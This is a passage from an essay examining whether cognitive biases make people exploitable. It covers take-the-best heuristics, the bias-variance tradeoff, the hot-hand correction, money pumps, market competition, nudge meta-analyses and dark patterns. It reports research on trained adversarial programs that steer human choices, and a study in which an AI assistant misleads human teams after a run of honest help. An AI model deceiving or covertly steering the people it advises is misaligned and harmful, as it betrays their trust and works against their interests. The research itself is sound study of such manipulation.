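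The evidence is much weaker for premise 2, that the departures survive learning and changes of context. Many Labs showed that new groups of people make the same errors on the same problem, but not that a given person keeps making them when the problem changes. Conjunction errors fall sharply when people count individuals, play for money or talk to one another. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) identifies the belief that biases are as stubborn as visual illusions as one of the weak links in the case for governments that steer people's choices. The comparison with vision also implies less stubbornness than it seems to. Kahneman and Tversky themselves noted that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, disappears when someone draws a rectangular frame around the lines.

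This is encouraging only for people who meet the helpful version of a problem. Whoever writes the message usually decides whether it mentions survivors or deaths, which number comes first, and whether readers have time to compare. A persuader who controls the context can exploit errors that depend on it as reliably as fixed ones.

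## When simple heuristics beat complex reasoning

The experiments on Linda, framing and anchoring compare people's answers with a rule of logic or probability. We can also judge a method of reasoning by how often it gives the right answer about the world. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, prefer this test because they think heuristics exist to help people make reasonable decisions, not to keep their beliefs consistent. They found that some very simple rules predict better than methods that use all the available information. If that is common, psychologists have listed some strengths as flaws, and premise 1 of the exploitability argument covers less than it seems to.

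### Simon's scissors

Herbert Simon compared the sources of rational behaviour to the blades of a pair of scissors. One is the mind, with its limited knowledge and computing power, and the other is the environment. Studying either alone does not explain rational behaviour.

A fielder, for example, can catch a ball without calculating where it will land. She fixes her eyes on it and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, which brings her to the right spot. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, point out that bats, birds and dragonflies pursuing prey, and dogs chasing a Frisbee, do much the same thing. The rule works because of how objects move through the air, so it wouldn't help her find a ball that had rolled into long grass.

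In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer's research group set out to study both the mind's capacities and the structure of its environment, an approach they called ecological rationality. They described each heuristic precisely enough for a computer to run it, which avoids the vagueness that Gigerenzer disliked in labels such as "representativeness". A full description covers where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide.

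Todd and Gigerenzer open with a set of questions that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed for classifying heart attack patients. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If not, and the patient is younger than 62.5, the risk is low. For older patients, the risk is high only if the heartbeat is rapid. A doctor needs at most three yes-or-no answers and ignores everything else on the chart, yet this procedure classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

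### Take-the-best

The group's best-known rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented in 1996. It is a way to decide which of two things has more of some quality. They tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

Someone who doesn't know the populations can use cues, which are facts that tend to go with size. Each cue has a validity. Take all the pairs in which one city has a football team in the top league and the other does not. The city with the team was larger in 87% of them, so the validity of this cue was 87%. The validity was 100% for being the national capital, 91% for having been an exhibition site, 78% for being on the Intercity railway line and 71% for having a university. The procedure has four steps:

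1. If you recognise only one city, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, consider the most valid cue that you have not yet tried.
3. If you know that one city has the feature and don't know this of the other, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 2. If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose that in 1996 a student has to judge whether Hamburg or Heidelberg has more people. She has heard of both. Neither is the national capital, and she knows nothing about exhibitions, so she moves on to football. Hamburg has a team in the top league and Heidelberg does not. She stops there and chooses Hamburg, which has more than ten times as many people.

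The same procedure gives her the wrong answer when she compares Leverkusen with Bonn. She chooses Leverkusen because it has a top team and Bonn does not, although Bonn is nearly twice as large. Bonn also has a university and an Intercity station, which Leverkusen lacks. Weighing these facts might have changed her mind, but take-the-best relies only on the first cue that separates the cities, regardless of any later evidence.

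Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with methods that their colleagues in statistics and economics had suggested. The strongest traditional method was multiple regression, which weights every cue so that the weighted sum fits the known cases as closely as possible. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of Germany's 83 largest cities. On average, take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best used only 5.9 of a possible 20 pieces of information per question.

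In some of these simulations, people who knew less did better. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the cities they recognised were larger than those they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone with this pattern of recognition recognises half of the German cities and knows nothing else about them. Recognition settles about half of the pairs and she guesses the rest, so her score is ½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%. If she then hears of all the other cities, she recognises both cities in every pair, so she has to guess every time and her score drops to 50%.

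The comparison with regression had a weakness, however. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the real populations of the same cities they then asked about, so they tested how well each method fitted known facts rather than how well it predicted new ones. They also assumed that people use take-the-best, without testing this in the article.

Todd and Gigerenzer report a better test, which used 20 data sets on different subjects. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on cases they had held back. The methods included Dawes's rule, which counts the cues for and against each option without weighting them, and "minimalist", which is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

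| Method | Correct on new cases | Correct on known cases | Average number of cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression worked best on cases the researchers already knew, but take-the-best worked best on new ones, though by only three percentage points. Even this small lead is surprising, because people have usually assumed that a simple rule gives up some accuracy for speed.

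Simple rules have also matched or beaten complex models in business. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, describes a study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, two business professors who were annoyed that managers refused to use complex models to predict which past customers would buy again. Managers at an airline assumed that anyone who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This rule was right for 77% of customers, compared with 74% for a statistical model that estimated each customer's habits. At a clothing retailer, the simple rule was right for 83% of customers and the model for 75%, and at an online CD shop the two methods tied.

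Gigerenzer reports that his group found data sets on which heuristics matched or beat random forests and support vector machines, two widely used machine-learning methods. These are counterexamples to some critics' claim that simple rules would still lose to modern machine learning, but they don't show that such cases are typical. Gigerenzer also accepts that heuristics do worse than well-tuned probability models when the risks can be calculated, as in roulette.

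### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. Anyone who makes a prediction from a sample of past cases could have drawn a different sample and made a different prediction. A method can therefore go wrong by being off target on average, or by giving predictions that vary a lot from one sample to the next. Statisticians call the average miss "bias" and the scatter "variance". When they measure error by squaring the distance between the prediction and the outcome, the parts add up:

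expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

The noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict. The rest of the formula takes only a little algebra, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. Let r be the true value, h the prediction from one sample, and m the average prediction over all possible samples. The error can then be split in two:

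r − h = (r − m) + (m − h)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (r − m)², (m − h)² and a cross term, 2(r − m)(m − h). Averaged over all samples, (r − m)² is the squared bias and (m − h)² is the variance. The cross term averages to zero because the predictions' deviations from their own average cancel out.

Suppose a café owner wants to predict how many cakes she will sell on a typical Monday, and the true average is 20. A complicated method gives 17 for half of the samples she might have collected and 23 for the other half. It is right on average, so its bias is 0, but each prediction is 3 away from the average, so its variance is 3² = 9. A simple rule gives 20 for a quarter of the samples, 22 for half of them and 24 for the remaining quarter. It is 2 too high on average, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is ¼ × 4 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2. If sales also vary unpredictably from one Monday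 to the next with a variance of 1, the totals are:

- complicated method: 0 + 9 + 1 = 10
- simple rule: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7

The simple rule has the lower error despite its bias. With four times as much data, both variances would typically fall to about a quarter of their current values, but the bias would remain. The complicated method would then have an error of 0 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 and the simple rule 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, so the owner should switch to the complicated one.

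Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, shows the same reversal with real data on a burglar who committed 15 crimes in Baltimore County, Maryland. A simple way to guess where the burglar lived is to take the central point of the crime locations. A more complex method calculates a probability for every part of the map, assuming that burglars tend to strike close to home. With all 15 locations, the complex method found the home almost exactly, while the central point was about 1.5 km off. Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 15 crimes. With fewer than nine, the central point was closer to the home on average, because the complex method's predictions varied widely from sample to sample.

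Take-the-best has a similar advantage. It requires only a ranking of the cues, whereas regression requires an exact weight for each one, and weights estimated from a few cases partly reflect chance. Sometimes the ranking is enough even when the true weights are known. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so adding everything up gives the same answer as stopping at the first difference. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues can jointly outweigh the first, and stopping early is sometimes a mistake. The formula applies only to squared error. Bias and variance combine differently when an answer is either right or wrong, as in the city quiz, so the formula does not exactly explain the results in the table.

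Statistical bias is a method's average distance from the truth, whereas cognitive bias is a departure from a norm of reasoning. The student who stops at football has a cognitive bias if the norm is to weigh all the evidence, even when stopping makes her more accurate. But the formula doesn't justify every cognitive bias. Someone who bets on the longer of two dice sequences, when the shorter must appear whenever the longer does, isn't reducing variance, because she already has all the information she needs and is choosing the worse bet.

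### The "bias bias" and the hot hand

In 2018 Gigerenzer accused behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no demonstrable error at all. Brighton uses the phrase in a narrower, statistical sense, for the habit of trying to reduce a model's bias while neglecting its variance.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is the belief that people overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones. In a 1978 study, 39 students estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Their estimates were too high for rare causes such as botulism and too low for common ones such as heart disease. But when two sets of numbers are imperfectly correlated, extreme values in one set tend to go with less extreme values in the other. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and also analysed the results in reverse, starting from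 the estimates. Causes that people thought killed between 10 and 100 Americans a year really killed about 50 to 500, so in this analysis people seemed to underestimate rare dangers. Random error explains both patterns, unlike a systematic tendency to exaggerate rare risks.

Basketball players and coaches have long believed in the "hot hand", a spell in which a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University, who each took 100 undefended shots. They reasoned that, without a hot hand, players should score as often after three hits in a row as at other times. This was true of all but one player, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

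More than thirty years later, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in this reasoning. Consider a player with no hot hand who scores with exactly half of her shots. She takes four shots, and a researcher notes what happens immediately after two hits in a row. There are 16 equally likely sequences of hits (H) and misses (M), but only six contain a shot that follows two hits:

| Sequence | Shots that follow two hits | Share of those shots that are hits |
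|---|---|---|
| HHHH | H, H | 100% |
| HHHM | H, M | 50% |
| HHMH | M | 0% |
| HHMM | M | 0% |
| MHHH | H | 100% |
| MHHM | M | 0% |

The average of the six shares is 250% ÷ 6, or about 42%, although every shot had a 50% chance of going in. If the researcher pooled the counted shots, she would find four hits out of eight, as expected. The average is lower because each sequence has equal weight, while the hits are concentrated in sequences with more shots to count. HHH contributes two hits to the count but has no more weight in the average than HMM, which contributes one miss.

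A researcher who calculates a share for each player should therefore expect less than 50% if there is no hot hand, and a result of 50% is evidence that players do get hot. The distortion is smaller with 100 shots than with four, but it was still large enough to hide the effect. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it in the original data and found that players scored 11 percentage points more often after a run of hits. According to Gigerenzer, this is roughly the gap between an average three-point shooter in the NBA and the best.

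The correction removes a favourite piece of evidence for premise 2, that biases survive learning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had cited fans' refusal to give up their belief in the hot hand as a sign of how powerful a cognitive illusion can be. But the fans refused because they had seen a real effect, which the researchers' method hid. The correction does not show that fans judge the size of the effect correctly or spot hot players reliably.

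### Rationality when thinking is expensive

Resource rationality, the other view that builds on Simon, treats thinking as an expense. On this view, a rational person uses the procedure with the highest net value:

net value = expected value of the result − cost of the time and effort needed to reach it

Suppose a shopper can choose a phone contract by guessing, by comparing two offers, or by reading every contract on the market. These methods get her contracts worth €60, €80 and €90 to her on average, and require effort she values at €0, €5 and €30. The net values are €60, €75 and €60, so she should compare two offers, even though she will often miss the best one. If the contracts were worth ten times as much, the net values would be €600, €795 and €870, and she should read everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow described such procedures as "fully optimal" once one counts the effort of computation.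 The explanation of anchoring as a sensible decision to stop adjusting applies the same idea to a single estimate.

Ecological rationality holds that ignoring information can improve a judgment even when using that information would take no effort. This differs from the case of a shopper who ignores most of the contracts because reading them takes effort, and who would do better to read them all if it took none. Take-the-best can predict better than regression even though the computer running the regression has all the cues and can easily combine them. A defender of optimisation could answer that an ideal reasoner would know how unreliable a small sample is and give it less weight. Brighton replies that this requires probabilities for everything that might be true, and that much of the uncertainty in the natural world cannot be expressed this way. Brighton therefore claims only that a heuristic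 predicts better than the available alternatives, not that it is the best possible method.

Todd and Gigerenzer also object that deciding how much to think can take more thought than the original problem. To stop at the right moment, the shopper needs to know what the next contract is likely to be worth before she reads it. They complain that the all-knowing reasoner Simon rejected returns "through the back door". Leonard Savage had a similar worry. He wanted to include the effort of thinking in decision theory but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

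This is a serious problem if people are supposed to do the calculation themselves, but less serious if only the scientist does it and people arrive at good procedures through evolution, habit or trial and error. Biologists explain animal behavior this way, without assuming that the animals calculate anything.

If resource rationality is right, people should make larger errors when the stakes seem low or thinking is hard, and raising the stakes should reduce them. Ecological rationality instead predicts errors when the environment no longer matches the heuristic people are using, either by chance or because somebody has arranged the mismatch. In that case, thinking harder with the same heuristic may not help at all.

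### Where the case for heuristics is weak

Someone who can choose the environment after hearing a judgment can defend almost any judgment. For example, most people think that heads-heads-tails is more likely than heads-heads-heads when tossing a coin. For exactly three tosses this is wrong, since each result has a probability of one in eight. But in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and heads-heads-heads in only 3. Gigerenzer concludes that the intuition is correct for ordinary life, in which people see many tosses in a row. He may well be right about where the intuition comes from, but such claims are more convincing when researchers specify the environment first and then test several methods in it, as they did with the 20 data sets. Gigerenzer also asks for this, and wants researchers to work out when heuristics fail as well as when they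 succeed.

Another objection is that the simple rules depend on work already done. Take-the-best is quick only for a person who knows which cues are best. In the table of results, accuracy on new cases fell from 71% to 65%, below that of regression, when the cues were in random order. A computer can calculate the ranking from the training data, but a person has to learn it from experience or from other people. The heart attack questions are also easy to use, but finding them took a lot of computation.

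People may also pick the wrong rule, or keep one for too long. Todd and Gigerenzer report that when asked which city was larger, over 90% of participants chose the one they recognised, even after learning facts about it that should have led them to stop doing so. They present this as evidence that people use recognition to make such choices. Since recognition was a good guide to size, following it may still have been sensible. But the result also shows that new information can matter little to people once they rely on a rule, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will notice when the rule has stopped working.

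Modern environments can differ from the ones in which people learned their rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers of 30% or less, even when the players are anonymous and so can't gain a reputation for toughness. Refusing to let others take advantage is a good rule among neighbours who will meet again, but in the anonymous game it only loses money. Similarly, trusting a familiar name makes sense in a world where people mostly hear about things that are large, successful or safe to eat, but advertising can make a name familiar without improving the product.

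### Whether the two schools really disagree

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that much of the quarrel between the heuristics-and-biases school and Gigerenzer's school is rhetorical. As Gigerenzer describes their view, the only real question is how far people depart from the rules of logic and probability. On this view, the first school emphasizes people's failures of rationality and the second emphasizes their successes, so they have little to disagree about.

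Gigerenzer answers that the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning, not how well people reason. He denies that logic and probability theory are the right standard for every problem. This is a real disagreement, because the standard determines whether a manager who ignores most of what she knows about her customers has made an error or used a good method. It also affects what governments should do, because if people reason well in suitable conditions, teaching them is a more promising policy than steering them.

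But Samuels, Stich and Bishop are largely right about the predictions. Both schools accept that people do well on some problems and badly on others, and much of the difference between their results comes from the problems they choose. Gigerenzer points out that a 1967 review of 110 studies judged people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. Many of those experiments gave participants real chance devices and plenty of practice. In one that Tversky ran as a doctoral student, each participant had 1,000 trials. Tversky and Kahneman's later experiments mostly used short written questions, answered once. People who learn probabilities from experience often choose differently from people who read about them, so both sets of results can be correct.

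How exploitable people are depends on how often they face problems on which their heuristics fail, and neither school has measured this. Tversky and Kahneman chose problems on which they expected people to make errors, and Gigerenzer's group chose data sets that varied in the number of objects and cues. In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample the situations in people's lives as carefully as they sample the people, but most experiments on judgment still use simplified, invented tasks.

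## What it takes to exploit a bias

Premise 3 of the exploitability argument is that someone who knows people's biases can move them far against their own interests. People can have a bias without being harmed by it. Someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller will probably never bet on the answer. A bias can also harm people without anyone else gaining, as when a man who always underestimates how long it takes to reach the station misses his train.

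A gym, however, can profit from a customer who overestimates how often he will exercise. Suppose it charges £10 a visit or £400 a year. He expects to come 60 times, buys the annual membership and comes 15 times. Single visits would have cost him £150, so he has paid the gym £250 more than he needed to. Premise 3 requires large losses of this kind.

### The money pump

Philosophers and economists have a standard argument that inconsistent preferences expose people to exploitation. Imagine a cyclist who compares bicycles two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of three features. She ranks three bicycles as follows, with 1 as the best:

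| Bicycle | Lightness | Comfort | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 3 | 2 | 1 |

She prefers red to blue because red is lighter and better looking, and blue to green because blue is lighter and more comfortable. But she prefers green to red because green is more comfortable and better looking. Her preferences are circular, so they violate the norm of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

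Suppose she owns the red bicycle and a dealer knows her preferences. She pays the dealer £1 to swap red for green, then £1 to swap green for blue, then £1 to swap blue for red. She now has the bicycle she started with and is £3 poorer. The dealer can repeat this until she runs out of money, so economists call her a money pump.

The dealer needs a good deal of luck for this to work. The cyclist has to keep trading and learn nothing from seeing the red bicycle come back. She must have no way out, or not think of taking it. There can be no rival dealer, because a rival could offer the same swaps for 10p. And if she looks three trades ahead, she can see where they lead and refuse the first one. Some philosophers have designed more elaborate series of offers to trap even a person who knows what is coming. They want to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so it doesn't matter to their argument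 whether anybody ever meets such a dealer, but it matters a great deal to premise 3.

### Whether inconsistency costs people anything

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for people who had lost money or health by being inconsistent. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences. None showed anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person in this way.

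They then looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The classic example uses two bets:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the first, which they will probably win, but ask a higher price to sell the second, which has the bigger prize.

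A trader could exploit this. Suppose a woman with $2 values the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5, but would rather play the safer one. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. She swaps it for the safer bet, and the trader buys that from her for $3. She ends up with no bet and has lost her $2.

Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In these experiments the researchers carried out trades like the ones above, and participants soon adapted. In one, the share of reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the third, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants. In the fourth, people made reversals as often as before, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%.

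People learned less reliably when nobody exploited them. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants made six such comparisons for real money, with no trader to exploit their inconsistency, and their reversals did not become rarer. People in the trading experiments seem to have learned from losing money, much as some professional traders overcome a bias with experience.

For other kinds of inconsistency, the evidence of harm is even thinner. The review found hundreds of studies of framing effects, but the only hint of harm came from some negotiation experiments in which business students' grades could depend on the deals they made. It also found 200 publications on choices that change when a third option appears, none of which demonstrated a loss. Decoys work by causing this kind of change, so researchers had shown that decoys alter choices but not that they make people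 worse off. In 2011 the reviewers asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples the review had missed. One of the ten suggestions they received deserved a closer look. It was an experiment with hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule, similar to Tversky and Kahneman's dice bet for real money.

Some inconsistencies are harmless or even useful. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two, which breaks a textbook rule about adding options. In an experiment with more than 800 participants, those whose choices were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than the others. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about prostate cancer screening among 125 academics, most of them economists. How consistent a person's probability estimates were did not correlate with how accurate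 they were, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Gigerenzer uses the review to criticize the case for governments steering people's choices. That case assumes that people make systematic errors, cannot easily unlearn them and are seriously harmed by them. These assumptions closely resemble premises 1 to 3, and Gigerenzer considers the missing evidence of harm a serious gap. Despite his doubts about premise 3, he warns that governments or companies could combine such steering with large amounts of personal data for "the massive manipulation of people's goals and preferences".

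Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show there are none. Most researchers never looked, perhaps because they thought the costs were obvious, and those who looked and found nothing may have struggled to publish. The money pump is also a very demanding test. A buyer who pays £9,000 too much for a house because the seller named a high price first has lost as much as the cyclist would in 3,000 rounds of trading. She makes the mistake once and may never discover it, so she has little chance to learn from it.

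The review is less relevant to persuasion than it first appears, because people with consistent beliefs can still do great harm. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, which is consistent because the probabilities add up to 100%. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment because of a similar belief, and by one estimate the delay caused about 330,000 deaths. A persuader who can plant such a false belief does not need a money pump to do harm.

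### How competition protects consumers

A rival dealer would stop the money pump from working. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) model consumers who can have very unusual preferences and any beliefs about what they will do in future, including people who always plan to start saving next month. They prove that in a competitive market no such consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, which economists call a Dutch book. A monopolist could exploit the same consumer because no rival would compete away the profit.

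The bicycles give a sense of why. Suppose many dealers buy and sell at the same market prices, which are £300 for red, £320 for green and £310 for blue. The cyclist pays £20 to move from red to green. She gets £10 back when she moves from green to blue, and another £10 when she returns to red. The total cost of going round the circle is always zero, whatever the prices are:

(green − red) + (blue − green) + (red − blue) = 0

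She has wasted an afternoon but lost no money. Real trades also have costs, such as a delivery fee for each swap. An earlier version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), included such costs and found Dutch books plausible only when people are wrong about their own future behaviour, as the gym member is. If the cyclist knew that she would end up with the red bicycle again, she would not pay the first delivery fee.

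This seems to contradict Hanson and Kysar, who expected market forces to push firms towards exploiting consumers, but they had in mind buyers who underestimate a product's danger, whereas the theorem concerns people who misjudge themselves. The theorem also rules out only trades that leave a person with strictly less than she had. If she pays the market price for a product she wants only because of clever advertising, that is an ordinary purchase under the theorem. Competition therefore protects people well against a dealer who overcharges for swaps, but much less well against coming to want the wrong thing. This protection also requires people to compare offers, so a person who takes all her advice from one trusted chatbot is closer to the monopolist's customer.

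### Training a machine to steer choices

The strongest laboratory evidence for exploitation comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained one program to imitate people and another to find the first program's weak points, then tested the second on real people. They did not start from a list of known biases.

The researchers first collected data from people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then stopped training this model and used it to simulate a person while they trained an "adversary" against it. The adversary decided what the simulated person would see or win next, and it received a point whenever the simulated person did what the researchers had specified. It took hundreds of thousands of steps to learn which sequences worked, so training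 it directly on humans would have taken far too long.

The first task was a game of 100 choices between two squares on a screen. After each choice, the participant saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary had to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it could not simply give the target more rewards. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, whereas one might expect about half if the squares paid equally.

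The adversary achieved this through timing. It placed rewards on the target square early, until the participant was choosing it regularly. It then placed rewards on the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen and the target looked like the better square. Some participants tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square on the turn they went back.

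The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press the space bar quickly when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention was slipping, but spread them out enough that people didn't expect them.

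The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the participant received 20 units and could pass any number to a partner, the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the participant passed, and the adversary decided how much to return. If the participant invested 10 units, the adversary received 30. Returning 10 would leave both with 20 for the round, while returning nothing would leave the participant with 10 and the adversary with 30.

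One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. A second version aimed to equalize the two players' total earnings, and it produced a smaller gap than either the first version or the random partner. The method can therefore steer people towards fair outcomes as well as exploit them.

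These results support premise 3 in one important respect, because the adversary found strategies that worked on strangers without being given a theory of human weakness. But the tasks were very narrow. Participants had two to five kinds of response, played for cents, and could not talk to anyone, consult another source or deal with someone else. The adversary controlled everything they learned about the game. Its success also depended on an accurate model of people. When an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm was run against the model of human players, the share of target choices was only 58%.

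The results also clarify when learning protects people. In the experiments on preference reversals, participants could see that they were losing money, and most changed their behaviour. In the game with two squares, participants never saw the rewards they had missed. They were still learning, and the adversary exploited this by choosing what they learned from.

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) studied a similar problem mathematically. They considered an algorithm that advises a person and knows how that person combines its advice with other information, and worked out when it could fully control the final decision. The algorithm could often learn what it needed from past interactions with the person, even if it had given only truthful advice then. But this result assumes that the person follows a fixed rule. They separately consider a person who knows about the manipulation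 and responds strategically.

### The choice engineering competition

The game with the two squares came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced an international competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice would steer people's choices better than general psychological principles. Each team submitted either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that responded to the player's choices. The rules again required 25 rewards on each side, and the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

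*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, which was based on a psychological hunch that people like regularity. At first it rewarded every second click on the target side, later every third click, and so on. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped and resumed only after the player returned to the target. The program mostly placed the other side's rewards where a player following the pattern would miss them, or left them until the end. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

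According to *Behind RaCaS*, one team member's account of the work, the idea came from informal tests on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team's best fixed schedule, which could not react to the player, reached about 64%. Adapting to the individual helped, but the fixed schedule already achieved most of the effect.

The winning program was nearly as successful as Dezfouli's trained adversary, although the two were tested on different groups of people. In this simple setting, machine learning had no obvious advantage over a strategy devised by a few researchers, which matters for premise 4. *Learning to Lie* (2025) suggests the opposite. In its experiment, an AI assistant helped teams of people honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. An attack based on a model trained on data significantly reduced the teams' scores compared with a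 projection from the honest rounds. An attack based on a psychological theory had a smaller effect that could have been chance. The experiment had only 25 teams, so it is weak evidence about which approach is better in general.

Players in the competition earned about as many rewards as they would have by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average, and the rest earned 24.6 cents. Strongly steering people's behaviour therefore cost them three or four cents. The loss was small partly because the stakes were low, but it shows why a large shift in choices is not enough to establish premise 3, which also requires that people have something valuable to lose.

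People also differed a lot in how susceptible they were. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, used simpler networks to analyse how manipulation works in the two-choice game and the space-bar task. It classed 36% of people as resistant, and people's behaviour before the manipulation began partly predicted who would be susceptible (a correlation of −0.60). This is useful to a manipulator looking for easy targets. It may also help defenders, and the paper proposes using the same kind of model to check records of user behaviour for signs of covert steering.

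### Nudges in the field

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence on using biases to change behaviour comes from nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while keeping all the options open and the financial incentives much the same. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Governments usually intend nudges to help people, but nudges work through the same tendencies that a manipulator would exploit. Their effects therefore give an idea of how far someone who understands biases well can move the public.

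In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. But journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. If 100 teams test a reminder letter that does nothing, two or three will find a significant improvement by chance, and anyone who reads only those results will think the letter works. Small trials make the problem worse, because they reach significance only when their estimate happens to be large.

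*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Journals have also retracted several well-known nudge studies, including one on using a decoy to improve hand hygiene.

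*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* points out that such a correction depends on assumptions about which results are missing. An average over very different interventions can also hide some that work well. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data as showing that nudges do not reliably have large effects. On that reading, certain nudges could still have large effects on certain people.

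It is better to look at a set of trials from which nothing is missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full records of two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that design and test nudges for government. The records covered 126 randomised trials with 23 million people. They compared these with nudge trials in academic journals:

| Trials | Average increase in people who acted | Relative increase |
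|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. The nudge units did change behaviour, but if 17 or 18 people in 100 would have acted anyway, a typical nudge added only one or two more.

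Small effects can matter when they reach many people. An increase of 1.4 percentage points among 23 million people would mean 322,000 extra actions, enough to interest a health department or a political campaign. This supports the claim that biases can be exploited at scale, but not the claim that a manipulator can strongly influence any particular person.

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, not on whether people decide automatically or deliberately, or on whether they know about the nudge. If so, success in getting people to do something they had been putting off gives little reason to expect success against their wishes. This counts against premise 3, which is about people acting against their own interests. But telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to protect them either.

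### Why dark patterns may work better

A dark pattern is a website or app design that steers users into choices they would probably not otherwise make, such as a bright "accept" button beside a barely visible "decline", or a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes many of these as exploiting cognitive biases. It quotes Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who compares exploiting biases to hacking, with flaws in people's thinking as the weak points.

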